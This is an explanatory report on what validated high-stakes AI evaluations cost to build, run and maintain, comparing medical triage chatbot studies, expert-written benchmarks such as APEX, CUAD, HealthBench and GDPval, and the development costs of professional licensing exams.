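# What Validated High-Stakes AI Evaluations Cost and Who Should Pay for Them

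## What makes an AI evaluation validated, and which costs count

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It includes the tasks, the scoring and the interpretation of the score. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A single question, case or task in a test is called an item. Developers report benchmark scores when they release models, and governments have begun to rely on them too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act and the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute as examples.

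In medicine, law and finance, a misleading score can do someone real harm, so a test in those fields needs validation as well as hard questions. Validation means evidence that the score supports the decision people base on it. Gathering that evidence takes expert time, and its price is hard to estimate, partly because "the cost of a benchmark" can mean several different things. Expert-written AI benchmarks, professional licensing exams and the outcome measures of clinical trials each offer a reference price, but only once it is clear what the price has to include.

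### A test of whether a chatbot recognises emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, advises people how urgently to see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. This gave them 60 test items, each a short case description, or vignette. For each item, the chatbot chose a level of urgency, from "monitor at home" up to "go to the emergency department". Three physicians independently set the correct answers and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances to get 960 responses. When the emergency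 department was the only correct answer, the chatbot recommended less urgent care 51.6% of the time.

Grading a forced choice between four letters requires only an answer key. If the chatbot had replied in prose, the graders would have needed a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, such as "tells the patient to go to hospital now". The team published its vignettes, so anyone can check the work, but the text can also end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. Test builders guard against this with held-out items, which they keep secret so that developers cannot train on them. A human baseline is the performance of qualified people on the same items under stated conditions. Physicians who write the answer key cannot provide that baseline, because they define which answers are correct.

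### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a test score. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that researchers validate the inference they draw from a score, not the test itself, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts this view for language technology. The same 60 vignettes might support the claim that a chatbot underrates asthma attacks described in a certain way, but not the claim that it misdirects half of all users in an emergency. A claim of validity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a context of use, which is the population, setting and decision the measure is meant for.

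Content validity is evidence that the items cover what matters in the domain. The triage test covered 21 medical domains, but only four vignettes had the emergency department as their single right answer, and those four described two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma alone accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. When Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a supplementary set on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would cut the miss rate from about a half to about a sixth. Both rates are correct, but the result depends mostly on which emergencies are included.

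An evaluation is reliable if the same system would get much the same score from another run, another grader or a trivially different format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original vignettes to six leading models, though not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was 50% when the same cases were written in a patient's language and the models answered in prose, and 21% when the models had to answer that same message with one letter. Every miss in prose was advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many of the answers told the patient what to check first and when to go to hospital instead. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in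 how graders scored it. Still, an undertriage rate that changes this much with the answer format is a poor basis for a safety decision.

In their audit, a physician who had not seen the graders' labels reviewed a sample of 24 answers, weighted towards difficult ones. On the 15 most contested, the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the answer key's range only six times. The three original physicians had worked from the same dossier of guidelines, so their high agreement is good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence that other doctors would accept the key.

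Criterion validity is evidence that scores agree with or predict an outcome outside the test, such as patient harm. Having experts write the test does not provide this evidence, as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Tested alone, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the UK public to work through the scenarios with one of those models or, in the control group, with any source they liked. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better.

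The transcripts partly explain this. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave incomplete information, and users often left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. On 236 exam-style questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%, and simulated patients only weakly predicted the human results. The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones may serve users better, but high scores on similar questions would not show that they do.

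*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) breaks the trial's gap into parts. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' wording replaced doctors' wording, then to 64% when a single message became a conversation, and to 34% when real people made the final decision. A benchmark builder can reproduce the first 31 points of the fall with more realistic items, but measuring the remaining 30 requires observing what people do. This split is a rough diagnosis of one trial and may not hold for others, but it matters for cost because writing items and running outcome studies are different kinds of expense.

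Hospital records offer a cheaper criterion. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each question in MedQA, a benchmark drawn from US medical licensing questions, to ten real patient notes that centered on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. On the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it scored 29%, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the matching cases. The matching was crude and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so the study shows that this kind of check is possible more than it settles whether MedQA is valid.

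### How often builders supply the evidence

Reviewers of benchmarks usually discuss construct validity, a broad term for whether a test measures the concept its builders name. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, a generous count because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (32.4%) compared models with a human baseline, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

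In *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that 14 of the benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor any statistical uncertainty. They left out construct validity because judging it would take in-depth work by experts in each field. A benchmark with clean code and good documentation can therefore score well and still measure the wrong thing.

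In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and remark that "few, if any" benchmarks have gone through this kind of validation. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one widely reported test of social bias tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. A hospital that relies on a benchmark's label when buying a model may therefore not get the quality the label describes.

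### The steps of building such a test

A validated version of the emergency test would take roughly nine steps.

1. Define the use. "Medical safety" is too vague. "Deciding whether to release a chatbot that advises adults at home who describe new symptoms in their own words" is specific enough to check.

2. Sample the domain. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, drew 45 vignettes from two weeks of posts on a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors, with quotas to match the symptoms that users of such apps report. Compared with an older set that clinicians had written, scores changed and so did the ranking of the best apps and models. Random sampling has its own weakness, as *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* explains: common complaints crowd out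 rare emergencies, so builders have to add those deliberately. One source for them is the record of past mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used real cases that health services had triaged wrongly and reported to regulators.

3. Write the items and the key. For the 30 scenarios above, the key rested on 85 guideline citations from 58 professional bodies.

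4. Review the items. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a second physician check their 60 rewritten vignettes, eight had changed the urgency or the content and needed replacing. Trial data can help too: *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* used 3,960 judgements from 198 laypeople to narrow a set of vignettes down. An item that survives review and enters the final test is an accepted item. It is the fairest unit for comparing costs, because the rejected items took work as well.

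5. Check the grader, whether human or machine. Two language models that graded the prose answers in the triage replication disagreed on 11.5% of them. Human panels are often thin: Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer and commonly used rubrics of the researchers' own making.

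6. Collect a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had to hand.

7. Set the pass mark. Standard setting is the procedure by which experts fix the score that counts as passing. Borrowing the mark from a human exam is tempting and hard to defend, since examiners chose it with human candidates in mind.

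8. Run an outcome study, by randomised trial or by comparison with records. The outcome measure needs validating as well: *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against proxies that are easy to score but miss the ability in question.

9. Keep the test working. Guidelines change, items leak, and a test reaches saturation when leading models all score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose retiring and replacing a fixed share of the items at every round, on the model of supervised human exams.

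Few builders will take every step, and not every use requires it. A research group that wants a rough ranking of models can stop well before the outcome study, but a regulator or a hospital usually cannot.

### What high stakes add

When a mistake can kill, rare failures matter most, but an average score hides them and a small test is likely to miss them. Suppose a chatbot gets every item right on a test drawn independently from the emergencies real users bring. With four items, a perfect score rules out, at 95% confidence, only true miss rates above about 53%. With 50 items, it rules out rates above about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 items, each with an answer key that doctors will stand behind. Certifying a good system is therefore more expensive than exposing a bad one, which a small sample can do. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose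 large language models*, three newer chatbots each undertriaged between 8% and 22% of 50 high-risk responses, which is plainly too many.

The score from a high-stakes evaluation may decide whether a model is released or purchased. This gives developers a reason to tune their models to the test, and Wohnig and colleagues observe that AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals to stop this. Evaluators therefore need to keep test items secret and supervise the runs. A flawed test can also do harm by clearing a dangerous product or keeping a useful one off the market.

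### Which costs count

Building costs cover the first eight steps, and the builder pays them mostly once. Running costs recur each time someone tests a system, so they grow with the number of systems tested. They include computing, graders' time and, for a secret test, a controlled environment. Maintenance costs grow with time, even when nobody runs the test. Benchmark builders have tended to treat maintenance as routine upkeep. *BetterBench* scores it on working code, a feedback channel and a named contact, and a benchmark could have all three while its items went stale.

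Outcome studies fall into more than one of these categories. The first study is part of the cost of building the evaluation. But it tests the score with particular models and users, and if either changes enough, somebody has to decide whether the result still holds or pay for another study.

Cash spending also leaves out donated labour. Kopka and colleagues paid 202 laypeople a base of $1 for ten minutes plus two cents per correct answer on 20 vignettes, or about $280 at most before platform fees. The physician who checked 60 vignettes and audited 24 answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues was a co-author, and the paper gives its funding as "not applicable", so the laypeople cost more in cash than the doctor. Cash spending is the right measure of what a past project had to raise, but anyone commissioning the same work from strangers would also have to pay for the doctor's hours.

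## What expert-written AI benchmarks have cost

Professionals have written or checked many thousands of items for AI benchmarks, but the organisations that engaged them seldom publish the cost. Three projects have released enough information to calculate a cost per accepted item: 200 work tasks in medicine, law and business, 510 annotated contracts, and 79 medical conversations adapted for Japan. The costs range from about $73 to about $6,000 an item, partly because the work differed and partly because the figures measure different things. One is money spent, another is a guess at what the labour was worth, and the third covers only physicians' pay for revising somebody else's test.

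### The published prices

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and test material for AI developers, says it spent more than $500,000 on the first version of its AI Productivity Index, or APEX. The benchmark has 50 tasks each in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care, so the average cost was more than $2,500 per accepted task. In one published example, the model must write a legal memo for a client who inherited a musician's estate, determining who first owned the copyright in the musician's recordings. The model gets eight source documents, and the rubric has 22 criteria.

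Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* how Mercor produced the tasks. The company interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test of writing prompts and rubrics. Those who passed wrote prompts based on common tasks in their own jobs and found or made the source documents. Reviewers approved each prompt, sent it back or dropped it. Contributors wrote rubrics only for approved prompts, and each rubric then had its own review. Contributors started 300 prompts and reviewers accepted 200. Dividing the budget by prompts started would give about $1,700 per prompt, but many of the rejected prompts would have stopped before the rubric stage, so they probably used much less than a third of the budget.

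Mercor gave a round figure without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much went to the experts. According to Fortune (2026), the company advertised average pay of $86 an hour in January 2026. Mercor has a reason to overstate the figure, because it sells this kind of labour and gains if customers believe that good tests are expensive. But an outside customer would have to pay Mercor's profit margin as well as its costs.

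The largest figure of all is not a sum anybody paid. CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, consists of 510 commercial contracts in which annotators marked the passages that fall under 41 headings, such as governing law or limits on transferring the contract. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, value the dataset at over $2 million and give their inputs, so anyone can redo the sum:

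- 9,283 pages × 4 reviews = 37,132 page reviews
- 37,132 page reviews × 5 to 10 minutes = 3,094 to 6,189 hours
- 3,094 to 6,189 hours × $500 = $1.55 million to $3.09 million

"CUAD: An Expert-Annotated NLP Dataset for Legal Contract Review" gives over $2 million as a conservative estimate of the dataset's value. The paper assumes that each of 9,283 pages was reviewed at least four times, at 5 to 10 minutes per review and $500 an hour. With four reviews per page, reaching $2 million takes about six and a half minutes per review. At five minutes, the low end of the paper's range, the total is about $1.55 million.

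The hourly rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Large US law firms bill clients $500 or more for an hour of a lawyer's time, which also covers the firm's offices, support staff and profit. For CUAD, law students did the labelling and experienced lawyers checked it. Assuming a rate of $150 an hour for that mix of people, the same hours cost $464,000 to $928,000. Each contract then costs $910 to $1,820 instead of $3,030 to $6,070, and each of the 13,101 labelled clauses costs $35 to $71 instead of $118 to $236.

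*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) repeats the calculation and concludes that CUAD would cost around $2,000,000 "to replicate", which is the right way to describe the figure. But it credits the work to "over 40 lawyers" and leaves out the students, so a valuation of students' time could easily end up quoted as a sum paid to lawyers.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) is the cheapest of the three and the best documented. It is based on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which an automated grader scores responses against a physician-written rubric for each conversation. The team adapted 80 of these conversations to Japanese medicine and kept 79, with 1,022 criteria in total. They paid physicians about 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen a case. At an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, that is $5,700 in total and $73 per accepted case. The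 team budgeted an hour for each case, with 30 minutes for a specialist to revise it and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. If the doctors kept to the plan, they earned about $72 an hour.

The adaptation changed how responses were scored. In one case from Brazil, about chest pain, the translated rubric gave credit only for Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 model responses met that criterion. After the physicians revised the criterion, 48 of the 54 met it because they had told the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number.

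METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people on mostly software tasks, has spent more than $150,000 on human baselines, according to an author there. That is nearly a third of Mercor's stated budget for APEX, and it covers only paying people to attempt tasks, not to write them.

The table sets these figures side by side. The prices per item are calculations from the totals.

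| Project | Total | Accepted items | Price per item | Price per expert hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | over $500,000 | 200 tasks | over $2,500 | $86 (advertised average) | Mercor's statement of its spending |
| CUAD at $500 an hour | $1.55–3.09 million | 510 contracts | $3,030–6,070 | $500 (assumed) | replication estimate, with inputs from Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CUAD at $150 an hour | $0.46–0.93 million | 510 contracts | $910–1,820 | $150 (assumed) | same hours at a lower rate |
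| JHealthBench-L | 860,000 yen (about $5,700) | 79 cases | about $73 | about $72 (planned hours) | physician pay from Hisada and colleagues |
| METR's human baselines | over $150,000 | not applicable | not applicable | not stated | an author's statement, baselines only |

### Why an item can take one hour or thirty

An APEX task cost about 34 times as much as a JHealthBench-L case. Differences in hourly pay explain little of that gap. At $86 an hour, the $2,500 cost of an APEX task would buy 29 hours of work. Mercor pays some senior specialists over $200 an hour, but even at $200 the money would buy 12.5 hours, compared with one hour for a JHealthBench-L case. Some of the budget presumably went on staff and software, so these figures are upper limits on the experts' time. Still, they are far above the 3.5 hours an expert would need, on average, to do an APEX task.

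Writing a good task takes longer than doing it. The author has to assemble documents and, in medicine, often invent them, because real patient records are not freely available. The author must also foresee what a good answer could contain and break it into statements that a grader can mark true or false. APEX's medical rubrics average 36 criteria and its investment banking rubrics 20. If cost were proportional to the number of criteria, a medical task would have cost about $3,100 and a banking task about $1,750. This crude estimate suggests that the $2,500 average understates the cost of a medical task.

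*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, recruited 39 legal experts to turn court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases into 850 questions with rubrics. Each question took three hours on average, or about 2,550 hours in all. At Mercor's average rate, each question would cost $258, though pay in China may be much lower.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with two legal experts to produce the 864 consultations in *LexPilot*. The experts wrote sample dialogues for each of 36 types of civil dispute, and a language model generated the rest from 432 real judgments. The experts then reviewed every dialogue, restoring missing facts to the complete versions and deleting facts that the deliberately incomplete versions should not contain. They did not have to write an answer key, because the courts had already decided each claim.

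Across these projects, an item costs less when more of it exists before the experts start. Mercor's professionals began with little more than their own experience, PLawBench's had case files, and the Japanese physicians had finished cases with finished rubrics. They also had drafts from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which had searched for Japanese guidelines and cited them. The physicians accepted its version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. *LegalBench-RAG* goes further, converting four existing datasets, including CUAD, into nearly 6,900 search questions without new legal annotation. Pipitone and Houir Alami inspected every data point by hand, but the source datasets already contained the expensive judgements.

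An adapted test is limited to the original's coverage and inherits any contamination. The saving from reuse is also partly an accounting effect, because the $73 per HealthBench case covers only the revision, and OpenAI had already paid for the writing.

Published hours and counts need checking before anyone budgets from them. Shi and colleagues list 550 rubric items for 60 consultation questions, which is about nine each, yet give the average as 21. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, gives the average time to complete a task in its public subset as 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in one calculation and 9.5 hours in a summary table. A budget based on the second figure would allow about 40% more time.

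### Whose hourly rate

The hourly rates behind these estimates differ by a factor of nine. Patwardhan and colleagues value their tasks by multiplying completion times by median US wages, which works out at about $54 an hour for the public subset. The Japanese physicians earned about $72 an hour, based on planned hours, Mercor advertises an average of $86, and CUAD's valuation uses $500.

A median wage is what an ordinary employee in the occupation earns, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it probably understates the market price of their experts, who averaged 14 years of experience. Mercor's rate is what a freelancer receives, and the $500 is what a client pays a law firm. Someone who commissions a test from a supplier should expect to pay more than the freelancer's rate, because the supplier has to find, train and manage the experts and make a profit. They should not have to pay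 the law firm's rate unless they need a firm to put its name to the answers.

GDPval's tasks have an average "dollar value" of $391, which is the estimated wage cost of doing a task once. This figure doesn't directly measure the cost of building a benchmark item.

### How many experts check each item

GDPval's 1,320 tasks each received at least three human reviews and an average of five, or about 6,600 in total. After an automated screen, a generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. A specialist in the occupation then judged whether the task was representative and whether a colleague could complete it from the material provided. Another expert worked through revisions with the task's author until it met the standard. At first, the researchers reviewed every task themselves to find the best authors and train them as reviewers.

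Patwardhan and colleagues call construction expensive but don't say what these reviews cost. Their grading data allow a rough estimate. An expert who graded a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. If a review took as long, five would cost $430 a task, more than the $391 for doing the work. Together they come to about $820 a task, or $1.1 million for the whole set. This estimate doesn't account for experts drawing on work they had already done in their jobs, which would lower the cost, or for their seniority, which would raise it.

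Other projects paid for fewer checks. In CUAD, three more annotators verified each annotation. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 600 finance and 500 law questions from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. A second expert reviewed and edited each item and gave the author feedback. An independent expert later judged the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

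HealthBench was published with faults in its rubrics because the checking was too light. Over a third of the faults that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original English rubrics, rather than from translation or differences between health systems. One criterion deducted eight points for sound instructions on what to do until an ambulance arrives. In a case about postnatal depression, the same suggestion about skipping an antidepressant dose could gain seven points under one criterion and lose ten under another. Another criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Hisada's team attributes the contradictions to merging several physicians' criteria without reconciling them. Adding physicians does not help much unless someone then reads the rubric as a whole.

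The Japanese project gives a rough idea of the cost of finding such faults. Its second-stage reviewers flagged 65 of 1,020 criteria for changes. Review took half the planned hours, so if pay was proportional to hours, each flagged criterion cost about 6,600 yen, or $44. The true cost was lower, because the reviewers also graded model responses in the same sittings to check the automated grader. Even $44 per fault seems cheap for a rubric that could mislead a hospital or a regulator.

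### Labour missing from the totals

CUAD's valuation covers the hours students spent reading contracts but not the 70 to 100 hours of training each student completed before labelling began. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "dozens" of students. If there were 24, the smallest number that fits, training adds 1,680 to 2,400 hours, or another $252,000 to $360,000 at $150 an hour. The valuation also excludes the time lawyers spent running workshops and helping to write more than 100 pages of labelling rules. The contracts were free because US companies have to file them with the securities regulator. However, they are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than ordinary contracts, so using them saved money but reduced the benchmark's content validity for documents such as a small firm's lease.

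In the Japanese project, seven of the eight physicians were paid contractors and the eighth was a co-author. Authors, led by the physician co-authors, also settled every disagreement in a final review, where they resolved the polarity errors and contradictions. The project's account of physician pay gives no cost for that review, so the full cost was above $73 a case.

Recruitment can also be a hidden cost. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write GDPval tasks, and those it accepted had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Mercor's entry test was cheap by comparison. Two hours' pay at $86 an hour for each of the 76 experts who contributed comes to about $13,000, less than 3% of the APEX budget. Paying those who failed would raise this total, but probably not enough to change the price of a task much.

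### Large benchmarks without a price

HealthBench is one of the largest expert-written benchmarks in medicine, but OpenAI does not appear to have published what it cost. Its 262 physicians produced 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, an average of about 19 conversations and 185 criteria each.

Prices and hours from other projects give three rough estimates of what HealthBench's expert labour cost. At the Japanese rate of $73 a case, the total would be about $360,000, which is probably too low because those physicians were revising existing material. At three hours a conversation, as in PLawBench, and Mercor's average rate, it would be $1.3 million. If each criterion cost as much as one in APEX, it would be $4.2 million, but APEX's price also includes long tasks with several source documents, which HealthBench's conversations do not need. A little over $1 million seems the most reasonable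 guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

PRBench raises the same difficulty. It has 182 contributors, 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. Its expert labour would cost about $280,000 if each question took three hours, or about $1.7 million at APEX's cost per criterion. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the cost of expert annotation may be why earlier professional benchmarks were so small. PRBench's questions are designed to need only reasoning, and few of them include reference texts, so the contributors avoided much of the document work that an APEX task requires.

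The large benchmarks therefore probably cost less per item than APEX, and possibly much less. But a price per item is useful for budgeting only when the items are similar. An expert might answer a HealthBench conversation in minutes and need half a day for an APEX task, yet each counts as one accepted item.

### Which steps the money bought

Most of the money went to writing and reviewing items. Builders did less to establish that the items represent the domain, though some found cheap ways to do so. Mercor's experts listed the three to five most common tasks in their work before writing any items. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their share of US wages and matched tasks to a government database of what each occupation does. Before building LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues had 16 students read real cases and describe them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students among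 them mentioned 87% of the key details and the others 68%, which is some evidence that real clients leave out facts a lawyer would need.

Several builders also paid for a check on the automated grader, usually a small one. Mercor's experts graded one model's answers on all 5,818 criteria, and the automated panel agreed with them 89% of the time overall and 86% in medicine. Nobody reviewed the experts' grades. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade two models' answers to 101 of their 1,100 questions. In Japan, physicians reviewed a rubric and graded a response against it in the same session, to save reading time and recruitment costs. The automated grader was therefore checked against people who were revising the rubric, not against an independent panel. Two physicians who applied the same criterion to the same response agreed only 76% of the time, so an independent panel might well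 have graded differently.

Each GDPval task includes a professional's finished work, and experts rank the model's version against it without being told which is which. These comparisons make the test expensive to run as well as to build. For its main results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model across 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At about $54 an hour, testing one model costs more than $100,000. OpenAI also offers a cheaper automated grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts.

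None of the published prices includes an outcome study. LexPilot comes closest to using an outside criterion, since its answer key records whether a court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. But its clients are simulated, so finding out whether real people get useful advice would still take a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues.

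## What licensing exams cost to develop

Licensing exams are the closest long-standing equivalent to a high-stakes AI evaluation. US accountants have taken a uniform exam since 1917, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that develops tests for admission to legal practice, was founded in 1931. Exam bodies study the profession before writing questions, and they usually try the questions on real candidates before the answers count toward a score. AI benchmark builders tend to shorten or skip these steps.

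Exam bodies publish little about what their exams cost to develop. One often-repeated figure, $1,500 to $2,500 per question, comes from a passing remark about a business school entrance test. If that figure is right, a bank of 2,000 questions would cost $3 million to $5 million.

### From job analysis to finished question

Developing a licensing exam begins with a job analysis, a study of what practitioners do. *Licensure Examinations*, a guide published in 2000 by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, describes the usual method. Researchers interview practitioners, turn the answers into a questionnaire and send it to a large sample, who might rate each task's importance and the harm a mistake could do. Thousands of accountants took part in such a study in 2001, before their exam moved to computers, according to a chapter in *Elements of Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Glas,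 2010).

A committee then turns the results into a blueprint, which sets how many questions each subject gets. This step gives a licensing exam its content validity. Writing a blueprint for the chatbot triage test would have shown that it covered only a narrow range of emergencies.

Practitioners write the questions after some training. CLEAR advises them to write two to four times as many as the exam needs, because reviewers will reject many of them. Reviewers check that the official answer is clearly the best one, that the wrong answers would tempt someone who doesn't know the subject, and that no question gives away the answer to another. At NCBE, committees of legal experts do this, and two independent specialists in each of seven subjects then check for bias and legal errors. The whole process can take up to three years, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025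 Bar Exam* (2026).

The remaining questions are then tested on real candidates. NCBE's multiple-choice exam has 200 questions, of which 175 count towards the score and 25 are being tested. Statisticians look at how many candidates answer each question correctly and at its discrimination index, which is the correlation between getting that question right and doing well on the whole exam. If strong candidates do no better on a question than weak ones, the question is probably faulty. CLEAR suggests revising or removing any question with an index below 0.10. Collecting this evidence costs NCBE almost nothing, because it comes from people who are already paying to sit the exam.

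### Setting and keeping the pass mark

In the Angoff method, the most common way to set a pass mark, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
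| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The averages add up to 2.5, so the judges expect a barely competent candidate to get 2.5 of the four questions right. The pass mark is therefore 62.5%, which means a candidate needs three correct answers to pass.

Real panels can be very consistent. In *Automated Item Generation* (Westacott, Badger and colleagues, 2023), four panels of nine people rated the same 30 questions for final-year medical students, and the panels' pass marks all fell between 59% and 60%. The judging is also cheap. Nine people spending two minutes on each of 200 questions would work 60 hours in total, which would cost about $5,000 at the $86 an hour that Mercor advertises to its experts.

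Exam bodies change the questions at each sitting, so they also have to make scores comparable through a process called equating. Suppose two groups of candidates do equally well on 40 questions that appear in both versions of an exam, but the group with the new version scores six points lower on the rest. The new version is harder, so the exam body lowers the pass mark for that version. Many exam bodies convert scores to a scale so that the published pass mark stays the same from year to year.

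Because jobs change, *7 steps to develop licensure exams* (Dominiack, 2023), a guide from the testing company PSI, recommends starting again with a new job analysis every five to seven years. Redesigning an exam can take that long too. NCBE sent out a nationwide survey of legal practice in 2019 (NCBE, *2019 Year in Review*, 2023), and 2026 is the launch year for the redesigned exam (NCBE, *2025 Year in Review*, 2026).

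### What a question costs

The $1,500 to $2,500 range comes from Rudner (2009), in *Implementing the Graduate Management Admission Test Computerized Adaptive Test*. Lawrence Rudner worked for the council that owns the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. He gave no source for the range and didn't say what it covered. He argued that questions are too expensive to waste, and noted that the selection software had never used about 28% of the questions in one past set. Westacott and colleagues cite the range as an estimate of what a question costs to develop, but don't mention that it came from a business school test.

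Rudner was well placed to know, though, and his chapter gives a better-documented example of a budget overrun. When the council moved the GMAT to computers in the 1990s, its contractor expected this to cost $4 million to $7 million. It cost nearly $11.7 million, including infrastructure, partly because the contractor had badly underestimated how many new questions the test would need.

US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since Rudner wrote. If the cost of questions rose as fast, his range would now be about $2,250 to $3,750.

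CLEAR puts the time needed to plan, write and review each question that appears on an exam at two to four hours. At $86 an hour, that's $172 to $344. The guide doesn't say whether this includes time spent on rejected drafts. If it doesn't, and practitioners write two to four questions for every one they use, each accepted question takes four to 16 hours and costs $344 to $1,376. Even $1,376 is below Rudner's lowest figure, presumably because his price also had to cover staff, statisticians and software.

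A situational judgment test describes a work situation and asks what the test-taker would do, so it resembles a medical vignette more than a factual question does. For *Situational judgment tests* (2008), Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert emailed two developers in May 2007 to ask what a written test for one job in one organisation costs. The paper prints the answer as "$60,00.00 and $120,00.00", evidently a misprint for $60,000 and $120,000. At an assumed 30 situations per test, each situation would cost $2,000 to $4,000. The developers collect real incidents from people in the job, have another group suggest responses and ask experts to judge which are best. The price excludes any study of whether scores predict job performance.

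The most recent price is from a 2024 contract. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, hired the test preparation company Kaplan to write its exam for five years for $8.25 million, according to ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam drafted by non-lawyers with AI help*. Ten exams with 200 multiple-choice questions each would need 2,000 questions, which works out to $4,125 each if Kaplan wrote them all from scratch. This estimate is rough because Kaplan also had to produce study guides and wrote only 117 of the 200 questions on the first exam.

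| Basis | Cost per question | Bank of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR's hours at $86 | $172–344 | $0.34–0.69 million |
| CLEAR's hours plus rejected drafts | $344–1,376 | $0.69–2.75 million |
| Rudner's range | $1,500–2,500 | $3–5 million |
| Rudner's range in 2026 prices | $2,250–3,750 | $4.5–7.5 million |
| Kaplan's contract, all questions new | $4,125 | $8.25 million |

Anyone building a bank of 2,000 questions from scratch should probably budget $4 million to $8 million, since the lower figures in the table cover only the experts' time. A multiple-choice question costs about as much as one of Mercor's APEX tasks, even though those come with source documents and a long rubric, because an exam body has much more to pay for than Mercor did. By CLEAR's estimate, writing and reviewing a question would account for only a small part of Rudner's price.

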